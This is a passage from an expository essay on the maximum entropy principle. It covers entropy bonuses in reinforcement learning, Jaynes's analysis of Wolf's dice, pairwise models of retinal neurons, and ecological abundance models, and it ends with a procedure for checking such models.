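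The bonus is a design choice and doesn't measure anyone's ignorance. An engineer may know every reward and transition probability and still use it, because it makes the agent try more actions during training. For the single ticket, an agent that accepts the probability of 1/3 buys 97% of the time if α is 0.01 and 51% if α is 1, although the die is the same. Arguments that the maximum entropy distribution is the least biased description of what someone knows therefore don't justify the bonus, which has to be justified by better behaviour.

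One possible benefit is robustness. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the bonus protects an agent against certain changes in the reward. Suppose two actions are each worth 1, and an opponent who knows the policy can lower their rewards by d₁ and d₂, as long as

exp(d₁) + exp(d₂) ≤ 2

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, each with a reward of 1, and an opponent can change the rewards within a budget: e^(reduction), averaged over the two actions, must be at most 1. Lowering one reward by 0.5 then requires raising the other by at least 1.05. The opponent can reduce the expected reward to 0.36 if the agent takes the first action 99% of the time, but cannot bring it below 1 if the agent takes each action half the time. The worst-case reward equals the ordinary expected reward plus the policy's entropy, minus a constant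 (log 2 here). Maximising reward plus entropy therefore maximises the worst case, but only for an opponent with this budget.

Eysenbach and Levine show that, to protect against changes in the environment's dynamics, the agent should train on a pessimistic reward rather than the true reward. The pessimistic reward combines the logarithm of the true reward with the entropy of the next state. The entropy term favours actions with unpredictable outcomes, which was a fault when describing a taxi driver but here makes the policy harder for an opponent to exploit. Calculating this term generally requires knowing the dynamics, unless the randomness is the same everywhere.

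In one of Eysenbach and Levine's tests, a robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and they then put an obstacle in the way. An agent trained without the entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while one trained with the bonus used many routes and often got past. They add that this robustness appears only when α is relatively large, and they don't claim their method is the best available.

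### When the bonus misleads

A large bonus can also make the wrong behaviour optimal. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses a number between −1 and 1 at each of two steps. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. In the good state, the reward is 1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 for any other. In the bad state, the reward is −1 for every number. The best plan is to enter the good state and choose a number near 0.

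With α = 1, and ignoring a slight discount, the values of the two states are

V(good) = log(0.2 exp(1) + 1.8 exp(−20)) = −0.61

V(bad) = log(2 exp(−1)) = −0.31

The numbers 0.2, 1.8 and 2 are the widths of the action ranges. The bad state has the higher value because the agent can act freely there, so it chooses that state about 58% of the time. More training wouldn't help, because this policy is the exact optimum of the objective.

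The preference reverses if α falls below about 0.87. The preference also depends on the units of the controls, just as the entropy of the cubes depended on whether one measured sides or volumes. If a designer rescaled the controls so that the winning numbers filled half the range, the good state would have a value of 1, although the available rewards would not change.

Some of this caution is defensible. A robot that slips one time in ten should avoid the good state, where its expected reward would be 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. But the bonus has the same effect on an agent that never slips.

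Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any environment with continuous actions, one can add intermediate states that leave the truly optimal policy unchanged but make the worst possible policy optimal once the objective includes an entropy bonus. The theorem concerns specially constructed environments, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

Their experiments compare soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm with an entropy bonus, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which represents methods without one. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It learned to fly the quadrotor in a simplified simulation but failed in a realistic one, where PPO succeeded. SAC did better on three other tasks, including one in which PPO got stuck behind a wall. In a simulated hopping task, the bonus led SAC to try a risky forward lean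 that looked worse at first but made higher rewards possible later.

These comparisons alone don't show that entropy caused the failures, since the two algorithms differ in other ways. Better evidence comes from a state in which the vehicle was about to leave its path. Zhang and colleagues used SAC's own data to estimate the value of each action there without the entropy bonus. These estimates were correctly higher for a small range of actions that would steer the vehicle back, while the values with the bonus were higher for actions that took it further away.

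Zhang and colleagues then modified SAC to ignore the bonus wherever the two sets of values differed greatly, and this mostly corrected its behaviour with the vehicle and the quadrotor. They don't offer the modification as a practical algorithm, because comparing the values across all possible actions is unrealistic when an agent has many controls.

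## Testing a maximum entropy model against data

When critics pointed to a wrong prediction, Jaynes's standard answer was that the model lacked a constraint. Rau's *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell* advises experimenters along the same lines. If a maximum entropy model fits badly, "important systematic effects have been overlooked", and the user should add constraints until chance could explain the remaining misfit. On this view, a failed prediction is evidence about the world and doesn't count against the maximum entropy rule.

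### Wolf's 20,000 tosses

In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf tossed a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded the results. Jaynes analysed the results for one die after the chemist John Rowlinson criticised the maximum entropy rule in *Nature* in 1970. That die averaged 3.5983 spots, slightly more than the 3.5 expected from a fair die.

One can measure how badly a model p fits the observed frequencies f by

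2N · D(f‖p)

where N is the number of tosses. As in Jaynes's concentration theorem, this misfit follows a chi-squared distribution if the model is right. On average it equals the number of degrees of freedom, which is 5 for a die, minus 1 for each constraint taken from the data.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | .162 | .172 | .145 | .142 | .182 | .197 | |
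| Fair die | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | 271 |
| Average fixed | .153 | .158 | .164 | .169 | .175 | .181 | 204 |
| Average and share of 3s and 4s fixed | .164 | .170 | .141 | .146 | .187 | .193 | 9.4 |

The die was certainly not fair. Rau puts the probability that chance alone would produce a misfit of 271 at about 10⁻⁵⁶. *Wolf's Dice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion using Bayesian methods, finding that the counts are about 10⁵⁰ times as probable if each face has its own unknown probability as they are if the die is fair.

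Constraining the average roll removes only a quarter of the misfit, because the exponential solution makes the faces steadily more likely from 1 to 6, while the two rarest faces of Wolf's die were the 3 and the 4.

Jaynes then asked what could be physically wrong with a die. He had two suggestions:

- The hollowed-out spots shift the centre of gravity, the familiar reason for constraining their average number.
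- It is easy to cut two dimensions of a cube to the same length and harder to make the last cut match. If the die is slightly too long from the 3 to the 4, it will come to rest on those two faces less often. This is a reason to constrain their combined share, which was .287 instead of .333.

Imposing both constraints reduces the misfit from 271 to 9.4, so they account for nearly all of the die's departure from fairness. Each constraint is a number taken from the data and has a physical meaning.

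Whether 9.4 is small enough depends on the number of degrees of freedom. Jaynes first used five, in which case chance would produce a misfit this large about 9% of the time. He should have used three, because he had fitted two constraints, and the probability is then about 2.4%, below the usual 5% limit. Jaynes later admitted that his "hastily concocted argument" for five had bothered him. While rechecking it, he noticed the link between chi-squared and entropy that lies behind his concentration theorem. Rau reads the misfit as a sign of a further, very small imperfection.

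Jaynes's model passes a different test. *Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system* (Rau, 2010) compares sets of constraints by Bayesian methods and derives a rule of thumb for large samples, that extra constraints are justified only if they reduce the misfit by much more than log N each. For 20,000 tosses, log N is about 10. Jaynes's two constraints reduce the misfit by 131 each on average. Three more would reproduce the frequencies exactly, but would reduce the misfit by only about 3 each. So the model is probably not exactly true, but the data do not justify a more complicated one.

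### What improved the fit

The success depended on choosing the right features. Here is the misfit for other choices:

| Features fixed | Misfit |
|---|---|
| Average number of spots | 204 |
| Share of 3s and 4s | 72 |
| Average, and share of 1s and 6s | 149 |
| Average, and share of 2s and 5s | 165 |
| Average, and share of 3s and 4s | 9.4 |

The last three rows all describe a die with a shifted centre of gravity and one dimension of the wrong length. They have the same number of constraints and use the same entropy maximisation. Jaynes's argument about machining gave him a reason to expect one odd dimension, but he learned from the frequencies that it ran from the 3 to the 4. The gap between 9.4 and 149 is far too large to be explained by picking the best of three, but a stricter test would use half the tosses to choose the dimension and then predict the other half.

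Using entropy contributed little to the fit. If we keep Jaynes's two features but minimise the sum of squared probabilities, the rule that gave the straight-line die, the misfit is 10.7 instead of 9.4. The two rules give nearly the same probabilities because the die's defects are so slight. Someone who knew about hollowed spots and uneven cuts could have used either rule, but without that knowledge, maximising entropy would have left the misfit at 204.

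A defender can say that science normally works this way. Jaynes never claimed that entropy could discover the shape of a die, and his method is useful because it exposes a bad hypothesis so clearly. Rau agrees that statistics "cannot replace the creative act" of proposing what to measure. This is a good defence of Jaynes's practice, but anyone who makes it must give up the claim that the rule leads from data to probabilities without further judgement.

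Adding constraints until the model fits does not test the maximum entropy rule itself, because enough constraints will fit any data. With six outcomes, for example, constraints on five independent features can reproduce any set of frequencies. In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, Shalizi credits Jaynes with seeing the importance of testing models, but says that Jaynes's tests were inconsistent with his Bayesian principles and do nothing to justify the general prescription.

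The advice to add a constraint is sometimes wrong. *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009) compares the maximum entropy rule with Bayesian models of a die and finds the rule's answers unreasonable even with an average from twelve throws. According to the paper, advocates of the rule would blame "wrong or insufficient constraints". But the more reasonable Bayesian models often don't match the sample average, which is why they can have higher entropy than the maximum entropy solution. Someone with a small sample needs a looser constraint, and adding another exact one would make things worse.

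Shalizi gives a case in which a model matches its constraint and still fails. Some maximum entropy models of random networks produce two kinds of network, one on either side of the observed average, and almost nothing in between. If the real network lies at the average, the model reproduces that average perfectly but gives almost no probability to the real network. Generating networks from the model and comparing them with the real one would reveal this failure, but checking only the constrained quantity would not.

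### Pairs of neurons

In 2006 Elad Schneidman and colleagues applied the maximum entropy rule to recordings from the retina. They divided time into windows of 20 milliseconds and noted which cells fired in each. Ten cells have 1,024 possible firing patterns. The researchers required the model to match only how often each cell fired and how often each of the 45 pairs fired together, which makes 55 constraints. They then chose the distribution with the most entropy that met those constraints. Its misfit, measured by relative entropy, was about a tenth that of a model that treated the cells as independent.

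The fit looked like strong support for the rule. It suggested that any interactions specific to groups of three or more cells hardly mattered. If the same held for thousands of cells, one could describe a large piece of nervous tissue without measuring more than two cells at a time.

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, argued that a pairwise model's success in small groups of cells is no evidence about how it will perform in large ones. Their analysis identifies a crossover size, which is roughly the number of cells expected to produce one spike between them per time window. Below that size, a pairwise model will usually look good whatever the true interactions are, and its relative misfit grows in proportion to the number of cells. Most of the neural data modelled by then came from groups below the crossover.

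If each cell fires in 2% of windows, the crossover is at about 50 cells. With ten independent cells, three or more fire together in fewer than one window in a thousand. The record is almost entirely silence, single spikes and pairs, which the constraints already cover. With 100 cells, three or more fire together in about a third of the windows. The model's predictions about these larger groups get a serious test only in the larger population.

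The argument doesn't show that pairwise models must fail above the crossover, and researchers have since tried them there. In 2014 Gašper Tkačik and colleagues modelled groups of up to 120 cells in the salamander retina. The pairwise model no longer gave the right distribution for the number of cells firing at once, so they added that distribution as a constraint. They then checked the enlarged model on quantities they had not constrained, such as correlations among three cells. This is a good example of Jaynes's procedure, because the failure revealed a specific feature the model lacked and the enlarged model made new predictions.

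Even a good fit in a large group wouldn't show that the real interactions are between pairs. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) generated random networks with interactions among larger groups and found that pairwise models approximated them surprisingly well when the coupling was strong. The review *Recent advances in accelerated discovery through machine learning and statistical inference* (2017) explains that strong, dense interactions leave a system with few likely states, and that such systems tend to have large groups of elements that move together. Pairwise correlations can capture much of this shared movement. Neither argument establishes that this is why the models fit real neurons, a question the 2015 paper leaves open.

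Pairwise models do badly on some circuits. Leen and Shea-Brown (2015), in *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons*, simulated cells that all receive the same fluctuating input, a very common arrangement. The shared input produced strong correlations among groups of three or more cells, which the pairwise model missed.

A simplified version shows the size of the error. Suppose an input is on in 4% of windows, and each of three cells then fires with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and never fires otherwise. Each cell fires in 2% of windows, each pair in 1%, and all three in 0.5%. Maximising entropy with the right figures for cells and pairs gives 0.83% for all three. One could repair the model by fixing the triple as well, but the simpler explanation is a common cause that the recording doesn't include. (The correlations here are much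 stronger than those usually found in the retina, which is why the error appears with only three cells.)

The distinction matters when applying a conclusion about one tissue to another. *The structured 'low temperature' phase of the retinal population code* reports that activity in the retina falls into clusters of similar patterns. It infers that any population with similar firing rates and pairwise correlations would be in a similar collective state, perhaps including areas of the visual cortex. This follows within the maximum entropy model because firing rates and pairwise correlations are its only inputs. Two real populations could match in both and still differ in other ways, including their collective state.

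A recording of a thousand cells has nearly half a million pairs, more than most experiments can measure reliably. Christopher Lynn, William Bialek and colleagues therefore use only a small subset of the correlations, and have applied this method to more than 1,000 cells in the mouse hippocampus. They choose the subset whose maximum entropy model has the lowest entropy, because that model fits the data best. Practice has thus moved far from the idea that the most uncertain answer is always the right one.

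### Counting trees

Ecologists have used maximum entropy to predict how many individuals each species has. Suppose the species in a forest average ten trees each. If abundances of 1, 2, 3 and so on start with equal weight, fixing the average gives a geometric distribution, in which 10% of species have a single tree. If an abundance of n starts with weight 1/n, the result is the log-series, in which 27% of species have a single tree. Ecologists have long fitted the log-series to real communities.

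John Harte and colleagues derived the log-series without assuming the 1/n factor. Their theory describes each species by its abundance and the rate at which one of its individuals uses energy, and it fixes the community's total energy use. Adding up the probabilities over all possible energy rates leaves a factor of about 1/n, so the weights come from the choice of what to count as a state.

In 2010 Bart Haegeman and Rampal Etienne centred a critique on this dependence. They studied how individuals of one species are spread over an area, and showed that the prediction depends on the set of configurations, how one imposes the constraints, and the spatial scale. For example, if a plot with ten trees of one species is divided into quarters, how likely is a particular quarter to have none?

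| What starts with equal weight | Probability that the quarter is empty |
|---|---|
| Every way of assigning ten individual trees to quarters | .06 |
| Every list of four counts that adds up to ten | .23 |
| Every count from 0 to 10 in that quarter, with its average fixed at 2.5 | .26 |
| Every division of the trees between two halves, then between the quarters of each half | .27 |

All four are maximum entropy answers for the same ten trees, but they correspond to different assumptions about how the trees got there. If each tree lands independently of the others, .06 is right. The figure rises to .23 if trees tend to grow where others already stand, so that the chance of a new tree growing in a quarter is proportional to one plus the number already there. Haegeman and Etienne noted that ecologists had already derived many of the competing predictions from explicit mechanisms, and concluded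 that only a comparison with data could settle which assumptions to use.

In their 2014 defence of the approach, Harte and Erica Newman accept much of this. They argue that the rule often predicts well without any mechanism, and that where it fails, the mismatch can show which mechanisms matter. Tests of the theory support both claims. In 2012 Ethan White and colleagues used only the numbers of species and individuals to predict abundances in 15,848 communities of birds, mammals, plants and butterflies, and accounted for 83–93% of the variation. In 2015 Xiao Xiao, Daniel McGlinn and White tested several of the theory's predictions together on 60 forest communities. The theory again predicted abundance well, but it did poorly at predicting how body size varies with a species' abundance.

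That failure casts doubt on the derivation, because the link between abundance and energy use that produced the factor of 1/n also produced the wrong predictions about size. The log-series may describe forests well for some other reason.

An earlier exchange concerned how much of a good fit comes from the constraints. In 2006 Bill Shipley and colleagues predicted the abundances of 30 plant species at 12 sites in France from the average values of eight traits at each site, and accounted for 94% of the variation. But they had weighted the trait averages by the observed abundances, so the constraints already contained information about the abundances being predicted. Haegeman and Michel Loreau criticised this use of maximum entropy in 2008, and Shipley replied in 2009. In 2010 Shipley published a test that deals with part of the problem by repeatedly shuffling the traits among the species, refitting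 the model, and checking whether the real traits predict abundance better than the shuffled ones. The test can show that the traits carry information about abundance, but not that maximizing entropy is the best way to use that information.

### A procedure for checking

These cases suggest a routine for anyone who wants to rely on a maximum entropy model:

1. Decide which number the model is supposed to supply, before fitting anything.
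2. Recalculate it with other lists of outcomes and other reference measures that an informed person could defend.
3. Recalculate it with other features from the same data, and vary each constrained value by its sampling error.
4. If some variables affect others, maximise in causal order and compare the result with maximising everything at once. If the causal order is uncertain, try the alternatives.
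5. Predict quantities that the constraints did not fix, preferably in data held back from the fitting. Generate artificial records from the model and check whether the real record would be typical of them.
6. Report the range of answers, along with the choice that moves the number most.

Suppose we want the probability of a three on Wolf's die and know only one average from his tosses. With 20,000 tosses, sampling error is negligible. A single toss involves only one variable, so there is no causal order to vary. Seidenfeld's fourteen cases provide an alternative reference measure, which gives a three one and a half times the starting weight of a four. We can calculate the misfits only once we have the full record of tosses.

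| Outcomes with equal starting weight | What is fixed | P(three) | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six faces | Nothing | .167 | 271 |
| Six faces | Average number of spots | .164 | 204 |
| Six faces | Average square of the spots | .160 | 167 |
| Fourteen cases | Average number of spots | .237 | 1,585 |

Before the full record is available, changing the starting weights moves the answer by .073, while changing the feature moves it by only .004. A user who reported only .164 would hide the assumption that most affects it. For a cube, there are good physical grounds for that assumption, and the user should state them.

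The fourteen cases fit the record much worse than even a fair die does, so the record strongly favours equal weights on the faces. A defender of the fourteen cases could still blame a missing constraint, and could match the frequencies exactly by adding enough constraints. The comparison is informative only because both models had the same single constraint.

The observed frequency of a three was .145, below all the answers, which range from .160 to .237. That range shows how sensitive the answer is to the choices someone thought of trying, so it isn't an error bar. The average itself guarantees only that the probability of a three is between 0 and .80. No choice in the table allows for a die that is too long from the 3 to the 4, though measuring the die with callipers could have suggested this before Wolf tossed it.
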